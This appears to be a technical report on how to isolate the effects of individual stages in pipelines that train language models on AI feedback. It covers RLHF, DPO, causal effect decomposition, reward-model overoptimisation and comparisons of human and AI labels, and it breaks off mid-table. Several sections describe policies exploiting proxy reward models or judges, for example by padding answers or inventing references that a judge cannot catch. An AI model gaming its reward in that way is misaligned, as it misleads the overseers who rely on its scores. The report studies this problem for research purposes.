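# Experimental designs for isolating effects in multi-stage AI-feedback pipelines

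## Multi-stage AI feedback and why its effects are hard to separate

Multi-stage AI feedback trains language models on the judgments of other models, over several steps and often several rounds. It grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's responses and developers train the model towards the kind of response people preferred. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) credits RLHF with the success of ChatGPT's release. But human comparisons take time and money, so developers have handed much of the comparing to language models, some of which had learned from the judgments of earlier models.

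An early change in a multi-stage pipeline alters the input to every later stage. Suppose developers replace human labels with AI labels in the first round and the final model turns out worse. The cause may be those labels, the responses that the weakened model then wrote, a later judge that failed to catch the damage, or something unrelated, such as a longer training run. To tell these causes apart, researchers run the pipeline several times under different conditions, called arms, and compare the results.

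In this report, a stage is one step of the pipeline: generating responses, labelling them, training a reward model, training the policy (the language model that produces the responses), or evaluating the result. A generation, or round, is one full pass through the stages. The model it produces supplies data or labels for the next round.

### The pipeline, one stage at a time

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the version that became standard. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. The resulting policy then produced several responses to each of about 33,000 further prompts, and the contractors ranked the responses. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a network that gives any response a single score. It then used a reinforcement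 learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) to train the policy to earn higher scores on 31,000 prompts without human labels. Finally, the contractors rated the finished model's outputs on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training.

The step from rankings to scores needs a theory of what a preference label means. Most pipelines use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a labeller preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends on the gap between their scores:

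$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises that chance to 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to 95%. Training the reward model means finding the scores that make the observed labels most probable. The formula uses only the gap between the scores, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change the probability. Scores from two separately trained reward models therefore have no common zero, and researchers comparing two pipelines need an outside measure, usually how often one model's responses beat the other's.

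The policy does not simply chase the highest score. Its objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model from which it started, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the reasons for charging it: the reward model is accurate only near the responses on which it trained, and without the penalty the policy may settle on a few high-scoring answers and lose its variety. Training too hard against a learned reward raises the score while true quality falls, a failure known as overoptimisation.

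Rafailov and colleagues also found a way to skip the separate reward model. The penalised objective has an exact solution, in which the best policy is the starting model reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$. Read backwards, that solution expresses the reward through the policy's own probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In the Bradley–Terry formula the prompt term cancels, which leaves a loss for each pair of a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$:

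$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) lowers this loss with ordinary gradient steps. Each step makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, with more weight on pairs the policy currently orders wrongly. DPO is simpler than PPO and needs less compute, and many experiments on repeated feedback use it. It also merges two stages into one, so an experimenter has no separate reward model to inspect or carry over between arms.

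### From one generation to the next

People enter this pipeline at several points: they write prompts and model answers, compare responses, and rate the finished model. A language model can do each of these jobs, and when it compares or rates, it is usually called a judge. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, describe the replacement at the labelling stage as a change of one term. The probability that a model prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ replaces the probability that a person does, and the rest of the mathematics stays the same. They identify two open questions: how closely the model's preferences match human ones, and how its biases affect later stages. Experiments since 2022 have made considerable progress on the first question. The effect of bias on later stages is harder to measure, and it becomes more complicated with more than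 one generation.

Ouyang and colleagues note that InstructGPT's labelling and policy training can repeat indefinitely, with comparisons of the current best policy's responses used to train a new reward model and then a new policy. They did this to a limited extent. Most of their comparisons came from the early, imitation-trained policies, but some came from policies already trained with PPO. A model can shape its successor by writing the responses that labellers compare, by serving as the starting point that the KL penalty keeps the new policy close to, or by judging responses.

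Multi-stage AI feedback can be arranged as a chain or a loop. In a chain, each model labels or writes training data for the next, and this sequence of models is a lineage. In a loop, a single model generates responses, judges them, trains on its own judgments, and repeats the process with its new weights. Usage in the literature is looser. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) require only that a self-improvement cycle run without continuing human supervision, and they allow outside teachers, judges and reward models. By their definition, a policy that trains for ten rounds under a fixed outside judge is improving itself, even though it never judges its own responses.

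An experimenter can replace one link in a chain and leave the others alone, because the labeller and the trainee have separate weights. In a loop, every update to the policy also updates the judge. The only way to separate them is to keep using a saved copy of the judge, called a frozen judge, but then the setup is no longer a loop. If a model in a loop fails to detect a mistake, it will keep making the mistake and rating it as acceptable, whereas in a chain the next labeller may catch it. Either arrangement can also suffer model collapse, a loss of variety and accuracy over repeated training on model output.

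### Total and direct effects

Suppose researchers run three generations with human labels throughout, then repeat the experiment with an AI labeller in generation 2. For generation 3, they can have the changed model write new responses, ask people to compare them, and train a new policy on those comparisons. Or they can train the changed model on the generation 3 responses and labels from the all-human run.

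$Y(x,z)$ is the final model's quality when generation 2 uses labeller $x$ and generation 3 trains on data $z$. Generation 3 produces data $z_H$ after human labels and $z_A$ after AI labels. Rerunning generation 3 after switching from human to AI labels measures the total effect of the switch, $Y(A,z_A) - Y(H,z_H)$. Reusing $z_H$ instead measures a direct effect, $Y(A,z_H) - Y(H,z_H)$.

A developer deciding whether to switch to AI labels needs the total effect, because a working pipeline would generate fresh data after the switch. A researcher who suspects that AI labels leave a lasting trace in the weights, whatever the model trains on afterwards, needs the direct effect. The two effects can differ greatly in size and even in sign. For example, AI labels might do the model little direct harm but make its responses so uniform that people in generation 3 have no useful differences to judge.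 The direct effect would then be close to zero and the total effect large.

The distinction between total and direct effects comes from causal inference. Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013) illustrates it with a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which itself affects the disease or the drug's action. A researcher can measure the total effect to learn how much the drug helps under patients' present habits, but needs the drug's direct effect at a given level of aspirin to decide whether doctors should encourage aspirin use.

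Pearl further divides direct effects into natural and controlled ones. The natural direct effect keeps each patient's aspirin at whatever it would have been without the drug, while the controlled direct effect sets it at a level the experimenter picks. Suppose a patient takes aspirin only when treated, and the drug works only alongside aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero, because the patient would take no aspirin if untreated, but the controlled effect at a positive dose is not. Reusing the data from the all-human run corresponds to the natural effect, and training both arms' generation 2 models on a third dataset, such as a public collection of preferences, corresponds to the controlled one. Pearl adds that natural effects are seldom measurable in medicine, because doctors would have to observe the same patient both treated and untreated. But model developers can train the same saved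 weights twice, though chance variation between runs remains.

Under DPO, an experimenter can hold the dataset of labelled pairs fixed. Under PPO, the policy generates new responses as it trains, so the experimenter can reuse the prompts and the reward model but not the responses, and the comparison still includes some of the indirect effect.

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, define the effect of a training stage in similar terms. They compare the finished model with a hypothetical one that skipped every update in that stage but went through all the later updates on the same batches of data. In a feedback pipeline this is a direct effect, because the later batches are held fixed even though a model that skipped the stage would have written different ones. Retraining for every comparison takes a lot of compute, so Zhang and colleagues estimate the effect from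 a record of the original run, by approximating the influence of each update and adding the influences up. If the estimate for two stages together is always the sum of the estimates for each, it cannot show that one stage matters more when the other is present.

### Interaction between generations

The possibility of such an interaction is the main reason why testing one stage at a time can mislead. An invented example has two generations, and the labels in each come from either humans (H) or an AI (A). Every arm reruns generation 2 on whatever model generation 1 produced. Human evaluators who had no part in training then compare the final model with a fixed rival. The final model's win rates in each arm are as follows.

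| | Human labels in generation 2 | AI labels in generation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels in generation 1 | HH: 60% | HA: 58% |
| AI labels in generation 1 | AH: 57% | AA: 48% |

Researchers using single-stage swaps, which change one stage from human to AI labels and keep every other setting fixed, would compare HH with AH and HH with HA. They would find losses of 3 and 2 points and, by adding them, expect about 55% from a pipeline with AI labels throughout (AA), but it scores 48%. Switching generation 1 to AI labels lowers the score by 3 points when generation 2 is human and by 10 when generation 2 is AI, so the interaction is −7 points. Neither single-stage comparison would reveal this interaction, because neither includes the AA arm.

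Human correction could produce such numbers. If AI labels in generation 1 teach the model a bad habit, such as padding its answers, people in generation 2 may notice and penalise it, whereas an AI labeller that favours padding rewards it again.

The calculation is $48 - 58 - 57 + 60$. Statisticians use the same contrast for any two causes $a$ and $m$ with baseline levels $a^*$ and $m^*$. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives it as $Y(a,m) - Y(a^*,m) - Y(a,m^*) + Y(a^*,m^*)$. An interaction is harder to estimate precisely than a simple difference because it combines four measurements, each with its own error. With 1,000 human comparisons per arm, the standard error would be about 1.6 points for each win rate in the example, 2.2 for a difference between two arms, and 3.1 for the interaction. A true interaction of −7 would be just distinguishable from noise, but the 3-point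 drop from a single swap would not. These figures leave out the variation between training runs, which only repeated runs can measure. The number of arms also doubles with every generation added, which is why few studies run them all.

Interactions occur in real pipelines. In *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*, Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026) studied on-policy distillation, in which a small student model writes solutions and a larger teacher scores them token by token. They tested two preparations: a short warm-up of the student on the teacher's correct solutions, and extra reinforcement learning for the teacher on problems with checkable answers. After 200 steps of distillation, the student averaged 29.2% on seven mathematics and science benchmarks with neither preparation, 35.3% with the warm-up, 42.2% with the improved teacher and 43.8% with both.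 The warm-up added 6.1 points with the ordinary teacher and 1.6 with the improved one, an interaction of −4.5 points. Adding the two separate gains to the baseline would have predicted 48.3% for the combination. The comparison is imperfect because the warm-up in the combined arm used the improved teacher's solutions, and the outcome is test accuracy, not human preference.

In a starker case from the same study, reinforcement learning raised the student to 38.5%, only 3.6 points below its teacher, but distillation from that teacher then lowered it to 28.4%. Researchers who tested the student only after reinforcement learning would have recorded a clear success.

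The order of stages can matter as well. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on opinion questions that two demographic groups answer differently, and varied the share of each group's answers in the data. They ran five sequences of stages because, they note, a single sequence cannot separate what a stage does from what it inherits. One sequence was supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone, which trains a model to imitate given answers. The other four followed SFT with DPO, with GRPO (a reinforcement learning method that compares several sampled answers to the same prompt), or with both, in either order. On questions covered by the training data, the models exaggerated any imbalance in the data. The exaggeration was weakest when GRPO came after DPO and stayed strong when DPO came last. The researchers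 also took eleven versions of one model, each with a different political leaning, and trained them further on balanced data. Another round of SFT brought them all near neutrality, but DPO left them close to where they had started, which a test of DPO on only a neutral model could not have shown.

Developers of full-scale systems rarely try to separate the effects of individual stages. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe with a long sequence of reinforcement learning stages, does not attribute changes in benchmark scores to particular stages, because its developers did not track the same set of benchmarks throughout. They say their order of stages worked but do not claim it is the best.

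### What else changes with the labeller

Even a full set of arms is informative only if the arms differ in nothing but their labels, and by default they seldom do. The most obvious confound is the amount of data. AI labels are cheap, so the AI arm tends to receive more of them, and a better result may be due to quantity. Giving both arms the same number of comparisons, preferably of the same responses, removes this confound.

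Comparing models across generations also mixes the effect of repeated feedback with that of longer training, because a generation 3 model has been through more updates than a generation 1 model. A fair control is the earlier model, trained further on its original data until it has had as many updates as the later one. Matching the number of steps at one stage is not enough. For example, Acikgoz and colleagues gave every arm 200 steps of distillation, but the prepared arms had additional training beforehand.

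Policy drift is less visible. As the policy changes, it writes responses unlike those the reward model was trained on, and Liu, Shi and Sun stress that accuracy on the original responses does not guarantee accuracy on the new ones. A decline in later rounds may therefore come from an outdated reward model, whoever supplied the labels. The labels can also affect the amount of drift. If an AI labeller is more consistent than a group of people, fitting the Bradley–Terry formula produces wider gaps between scores, and the same $\beta$ then restrains the policy less. Setting $\beta$ equal in both arms does not necessarily make the drift equal, so experimenters should also compare the policies at the same KL distance from the starting model.

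The strength of the labelling model can also confound results. When a large model labels data for a small one, some of the large model's knowledge passes to the small one through the labels. An improvement may therefore be due mostly to the labeller's greater capability rather than to AI feedback as such. Using a labeller of the same size as the policy, or several labellers of different sizes, helps to separate these effects.

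The last confound affects the measurement. Human evaluation is expensive, and many benchmarks now use a model as judge. If that judge is the model that supplied the training labels, or a close relative of it, the policy has learned to produce responses the judge is likely to prefer. Its win rate will rise whether or not people like the responses any better. Held-out human evaluation avoids this by using human judgments that measure the result and never train any part of the pipeline. In the invented example, people did the scoring. A relative of the AI labeller, with the same bias toward padding, might have ranked AA first.

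## 2018–2023: experiments in which the true answer is known

When researchers know the right answer to every question, they can directly measure how far a feedback pipeline has drifted from it. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, used known answers to test a loop in which a model learned from combinations of its own earlier answers. They ultimately aimed to train models on tasks too large for a person to judge, such as choosing between two designs for a transit system. In their method, iterated amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current model answer those, and the person combines the results. The model then trains to give the combined answer in one step. As the model improves, it answers the easier questions better, which improves the combined answers it trains on next.

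### A loop with computable answers

Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five algorithmic tasks. One of them starts with a shuffle $f$, a rule that sends each of 64 items to a new place, and asks where item $x$ ends up after the shuffle has run $k$ times. The question splits in half:

$$f^{2k}(x) = f^{k}\big(f^{k}(x)\big)$$

The question of where $x$ goes in 2k steps can be split into where $x$ goes in k steps and where the resulting item goes in another k. A single step needs no splitting, because the rule gives the answer. The model initially answers at random, so only single steps are reliable. From those it learns runs of two and three steps, which make runs of four to seven possible, and so on up to 63. The other tasks were to evaluate a chain of variable assignments, sum a function over all inputs that fit a pattern, find the distance between two points in a network, and identify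 the tree in a forest that contains a given point.

A hand-written program split the questions and combined the answers, with no human involvement. A second network learned to imitate the program, so the researchers needed to call it only 6,000 to 24,000 times per task. They needed computable answers to score the model and to train a control arm directly on correct answers. The loop learned all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown compared with the control, and used about twice as much computation per question. The control needed tens of millions of correct examples, which would cost far too much if an expert had to supply them.

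Knowing the true answers also makes it possible to see how errors pass from one level of the loop to the next. On the shuffle task, combined answers at each level of difficulty were slightly less accurate than the model's own answers one level down, since a combined answer is right only if several smaller ones are. The errors stayed small enough for learning to continue, and two features of the setup helped. First, single-step questions, at the bottom of the loop, always received the correct answer. Second, the copy of the model that answered the smaller questions, and so supplied the labels, used a running average of the model's weights over about 1,000 batches, so it changed more slowly than the model being trained. Early trials suggested that this averaging made training more stable.

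The splitting program was also correct by construction. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn from its own earlier answers when the procedure for combining them is sound, but not what would happen if a slightly faulty procedure were repeated many times. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their results also don't show whether humans can split up interesting real-world tasks.

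### A reward model in place of people

No program can compute which of two essays is better, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treated the scores of one large reward model as the truth. They wanted to measure overoptimisation, which researchers had often noticed but seldom measured carefully, because tracing the whole curve takes more human comparisons than most can afford.

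The gold reward model was the 6-billion-parameter model OpenAI had trained for InstructGPT, and its weights stayed fixed throughout. The policy generated pairs of responses to the same prompts, and the gold model labelled the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. This produced 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers held back 10% for testing. They then trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on the labels. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters and represented the imperfect reward model a developer would have in practice. Finally, the researchers optimised the policy using only a proxy's score, and plotted the policy's proxy and gold scores against its distance from the starting policy.

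They optimised in two ways. One was PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws $n$ responses from the unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Although best-of-n changes no weights, it does change which responses come out, and the KL divergence from the starting policy has a simple formula:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The logarithm is natural, so the unit is the nat. Choosing the best of 1,000 responses corresponds to about 6 nats, and choosing the best of 60,000 corresponds to about 10.

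If $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the distance travelled and $R(d)$ is the average gold score, with the starting policy at zero, the curves that fitted best were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly further optimisation lowers it. Each method has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of its training data.

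With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the slope of the best-of-n curve, $\alpha - 2\beta d$, reaches zero at $d = 2$, which is 4 nats, or the best of about 147 responses. The gold score peaks there at 1, and choosing from more responses lowers it. At $d = 4$, or 16 nats, the gold score is back at zero, so the response the proxy scores highest out of 24 million is no better, as measured by the gold model, than one drawn at random. In general, the best-of-n peak lies at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and has height $\alpha^2/4\beta$. (A caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this curve cannot be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

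Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and only then extended the experiment to $n = 60{,}000$, where the curve still fit.

### What moves the peak

Gao and colleagues relate the two coefficients to different failures. If a proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, picking the response with the highest proxy score partly selects for favorable noise. When both parts are normally distributed with equal variance, the gold score rises by only half as much as the proxy score. Such noise can slow the rise of the gold score but can't reverse it, and they attribute most of the reversal to policy drift. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping. They associate this failure with $\beta$, which shrank smoothly as proxies grew.

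Two of Gao and colleagues' findings affect how to compare arms. PPO moved much further in KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so comparing arms at equal KL distance is fair only if both use the same optimisation method. A KL penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same curve of gold score against KL distance, without raising the score attainable at a given distance, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. Surprisingly, policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at nearly the same distance.

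They also worked out what repeated feedback should do. If a developer covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds and trains a new proxy for each, the gains add up to

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

which is $\beta d \log k$ more than a single round would give. Four rounds would add about $1.4\,\beta d$. The formula assumes that every new proxy has the same coefficients as the first and that distances simply add. Gao and colleagues did not run the experiment, but *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) later carried the design through repeated rounds.

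The amount of data proved harder to describe. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Going over the same comparisons four times brought no improvement, while four times as many comparisons helped substantially. Beyond that, Gao and colleagues found no tidy rule. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. A policy that may move only $K$ nats can gain at most $s\sqrt{2K}$. A set of $M$ comparisons, meanwhile, carries information about at most $2M$ responses, of which only a fraction $p$ suit any one prompt. The gain $\Delta$ over the starting policy therefore obeys

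$$\Delta \le s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The first limit matches the square-root rise that Gao and colleagues observed. The second means that a developer should let the policy move further only in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule by rebuilding the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000. The peak gold score closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$, which rises by only 40% when $M$ grows 500-fold. The exact form is less certain than the slow growth, because $\log M$ fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. They used best-of-n and a related reweighting of sampled responses, and left policy training and human preferences to future work.

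### Labellers who disagree

Gao's gold model was always consistent, whereas human labellers often disagree with one another and with their own earlier choices. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) simulated this inconsistency in *AlpacaFarm*. They prompted commercial language models, including GPT-4, in 13 different ways to imitate a pool of labellers, and flipped 25% of the training labels at random. Without the flips, the pool agreed with the majority vote of three people 65% of the time, about as often as a fourth person did (66%).

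Even when simulated labels agree with human labels on single pairs, an experiment that uses them may reach the wrong conclusion. Dubois and colleagues also tested this by running the whole experiment twice. They first trained LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, with several methods on simulated preferences and had the simulated pool compare the resulting models' outputs with those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model. They then repeated the training with human preferences and had people make the comparisons. The win rates for the models they trained and scored both ways were as follows.

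| Method | Simulated labels and judges | Human labels and judges |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best of 1,024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration (fine-tuning on best-of-n outputs) | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 52,000 examples | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 10,000 examples | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Fine-tuning on the preferred response of each pair | 36.6% | 37.9% |

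The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.94. The headline figure of 0.98 includes models that the researchers only evaluated, such as GPT-4 and the original LLaMA, whose scores lie so far apart that almost any judge would rank them correctly. The supervised models learned from example answers rather than preferences, so for them, too, only the judges changed. Only four methods went through both pipelines in full, and they came out in the same order, which is encouraging but not much evidence. Dubois and colleagues also skipped human evaluation for two other methods that had done badly in development, so the comparison could not have detected a good method that the simulator had wrongly ranked low.

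Small differences between models transferred less well from simulated judges to people. Simulated judges favoured the model trained on 52,000 examples by 2.5 points, while people favoured the one trained on 10,000 by 3.6. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the disagreement may be due to chance, but it limits how small a difference the simulator can be used to detect.

The gains from training on simulated labels did not transfer to human evaluation. PPO on simulated labels raised the simulated win rate by ten points, but human evaluators gave the resulting model a win rate of 43%, compared with 44% for the model it started from. PPO on human labels reached 55%. The simulator still correctly identified PPO as the best method. A study that uses simulated labels can therefore support a claim about which method to choose, but not a claim that its final model has improved.

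The inconsistency mattered a great deal. For comparison, Dubois and colleagues took all their labels from a single GPT-4 prompt, which matched human choices at least as well as the pool did but was far more consistent. Under human labels, and under the noisy pool, win rates rose and then fell as optimisation continued. Under the single prompt they did not fall, and best-of-1,024 appeared much better than PPO, which contradicts the human results. The single prompt was therefore worse for predicting the effects of training on human labels, but its labels produced a better model. When people judged the outputs, the model trained on those labels won 50% of comparisons, seven points more than the model trained on the noisy pool's labels.

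Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) combined the two designs in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They rebuilt Gao's experiment from openly available parts, using Pythia models as policies and proxies. Their gold model was AlpacaFarm's 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on human preferences. They ran each experiment with correct labels and again with 25% of the labels flipped. As in Gao's experiment, larger proxies and more data gave higher gold scores, and further optimisation made overoptimisation worse. Without flipped labels, however, they found overoptimisation under best-of-n hard to see, even when choosing from 12,500 responses, so from clean labels alone they, like Dubois and colleagues, could have concluded that best-of-n was safe.

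Coste and colleagues wanted to know whether several proxies would be harder to exploit than one. They trained five on the same data with different seeds and combined the five scores in three ways: by taking the mean, by taking the lowest, and by subtracting from the mean a penalty proportional to the variance,

$$R = \bar{R} - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(R_1,\dots,R_5)$$

so that a response scores well only if the proxies agree about it. For best-of-n with a 44-million-parameter proxy, combining proxies raised the final gold score by about 30% over a typical single proxy with clean labels, and by about 75% with noisy ones. The lowest-score and variance rules removed overoptimisation in both conditions. The plain mean did not when labels were noisy, because one proxy's large overestimate can still lift the average. Under PPO, the two cautious rules also needed a small KL penalty. A single proxy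 needed a penalty 20 times larger, which lowered the final score.

The five proxies also show why experimenters need repeated seeds. Some overoptimised and others did not, although all were trained on identical data. In one best-of-n comparison, the proxy with the worst validation loss was among those that did not overoptimise. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that proxies with equal validation loss would be equally robust, but small differences in that loss, at least, seem to predict little about robustness.

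### What a simulated truth can and cannot establish

Gao and colleagues gave their proxies an easy target. It was a fixed network built like the proxies, and its labels contained no contradictions. With enough optimisation, the true score still fell. This is strong evidence that overoptimisation does not require careless labellers or people with conflicting values, and real preferences are unlikely to be easier to learn. Later experiments that used clean labels and found no decline don't refute this. They suggest that noise makes the true score peak at a lower level of optimisation, within the range that a modest experiment can reach.

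The design also supports comparisons between arms, such as one proxy against five, because the same gold model scores every arm. It cannot show that a higher gold score is an improvement. Gao and colleagues give sample answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of ten responses was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 1,000 was about a tornado and scored −0.34, a clear case of overoptimisation. The best of 30,000 described a pothole and scored 0.55, higher than the sponge, though few people would call it the better answer.

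An isolated mistake like this averages out over many prompts, but a blind spot shared by the gold model and the proxies does not. If none of them can tell a real reference from an invented one, a policy that invents references loses no gold score, and the plot shows steady improvement where a careful reader would see decline. Shared blind spots therefore make overoptimisation look milder than it is. Gao and colleagues give correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not carry over to real settings, and their gold model and proxies all came from the GPT-3 family. Coste and colleagues used different families, LLaMA for the gold model and Pythia for the proxies, although both appear to have been fine-tuned on the same 10,000 AlpacaFarm examples. The overlap is probably greater in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty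 Estimation* (2024), where all the reward models and policies were fine-tuned from LLaMA 7B, according to the appendix.

The gold model and the proxy can also share an assumption about how people choose. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) simulated human choices with a reward model based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and used them to train 9-billion-parameter policies. Their algorithm, which updates the reward model continually as the policy changes, needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match an ordinary pipeline trained on 200,000. This fits Gao's prediction that fresh feedback helps, but the algorithm also changed how it selected responses for comparison, so the gain has more than one cause. The simulator draws its choices from the Bradley–Terry formula, and the reward model learns by fitting the same formula. Real people may not follow it. For example,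 they may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can represent. The simulator also judged the final policies, so a human evaluation would be needed to show that the gain in data efficiency holds for real labels. The paper's claim that this gain would reach a thousandfold at a million choices is an extrapolation.

Random label flips do little to correct for any of this. They make the proxy harder to train but don't bias it in a particular direction, as human errors often do. For instance, AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers and simulated labellers both preferred longer answers, and best-of-16 sampling increased the average length from 278 to 570 characters. This shared preference may explain some of the agreement between simulated and human rankings.

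Some recent work is more careful about what it claims. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), the gold evaluator was trained on votes on stories posted to Reddit, and the paper presents it as a learned reference point, not an independent measure of good writing. Researchers who study models trained on other models' output have often returned to targets defined exactly by a formula, as Christiano and colleagues did. They accept simpler tasks to avoid the blind spots of a learned evaluator.

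## 2022–2025: replacing people with models at one stage

Dubois and colleagues simulated labellers to make experiments cheaper. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had already used model labels to train its own assistant. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train a model to avoid harmful answers without any human labels of harm.

### Constitutional AI and its mixture of labels

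The pipeline begins with a model that Anthropic had trained on human feedback to be helpful, but not to avoid harm. Given a prompt meant to provoke a harmful answer, this model answers, criticises its own answer according to a written principle, and rewrites it. The principle is chosen at random from a list of 16, called the "constitution", and the model produces four successive rewrites for each prompt. Bai and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewrites and on the helpful model's answers to ordinary requests.

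The rest of the pipeline resembles ordinary RLHF. The fine-tuned model writes two responses to each provocative prompt, and a pretrained model uses one of the principles to choose the less harmful response. Bai and colleagues mixed 182,831 harmlessness comparisons, all labeled by the pretrained model, with 135,296 helpfulness comparisons, all labeled by people. They trained one reward model on the mixture and trained the policy against it.

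Crowdworkers then compared the finished models, the largest of which had 52 billion parameters. At a given level of helpfulness, they found the model trained with AI harm labels less harmful than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harm. Both arms used the same prompts and settings for reinforcement learning, but the human-label arm started from a pretrained model, while the AI-label arm started from the model already trained on the rewrites. Some of the AI-label arm's advantage may come from that earlier training.

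The instructions for the final comparison also suited the model trained on AI labels better than the one trained on human labels. Anthropic had collected its human harm labels earlier, from workers who tended to reward evasive answers such as "I can't answer that". For the final comparison, it told workers to prefer, among equally harmless responses, the one that engaged with the question and explained its objection. Bai and colleagues suspect that this change lowered the human-label model's score. To isolate the effect of the AI labels, Anthropic would have needed to train the same starting model on human labels collected under the new instructions.

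Some narrower comparisons in the study isolate a step. When models skipped the criticism and went straight to rewriting, small models' rewrites were more harmful, but large models did about as well as with it. A reward model trained only on human labels scored the rewrites.

The confidence of the labels also mattered. When the labelling model reasoned step by step before choosing, it usually gave its choice a probability near 100%, and policies trained on those labels became extreme. Limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% gave better results. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 99% preference implies a gap of 4.6 points between the two responses' scores, and a 60% preference implies a gap of 0.4. The same choices can therefore produce different policies, so an experimenter who replaces people with a model also has to decide how to treat the model's confidence.

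### The same pipeline with a different labeller

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024), Lee, Phatale and colleagues directly compared human and AI feedback, which they noted Bai and colleagues had not done. The three tasks were summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. For each task, they took response pairs that people had already labelled, about 92,000 for summarisation and over 40,000 for each kind of dialogue. One arm kept the human labels, while in the other PaLM 2 L, a large Google model, labelled the same pairs. In both arms, they trained a reward model from PaLM 2 XS, the smallest model in the family, and used it to train a PaLM 2 XS policy from the same starting weights with the same algorithm.

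This design swaps a single stage and is not confounded by quantity. Each arm reran policy training on its own reward model, so the comparison measures the total effect of the swap within one generation. People who had no part in the training ranked the results. The table shows how often they preferred the first model named, with the estimated rate for responses of equal length in brackets. The baseline is the starting policy, which had only supervised training.

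| Comparison | Summarisation | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels against baseline | 71% (59%) | 63% (61%) |
| Human labels against baseline | 73% (61%) | 64% (61%) |
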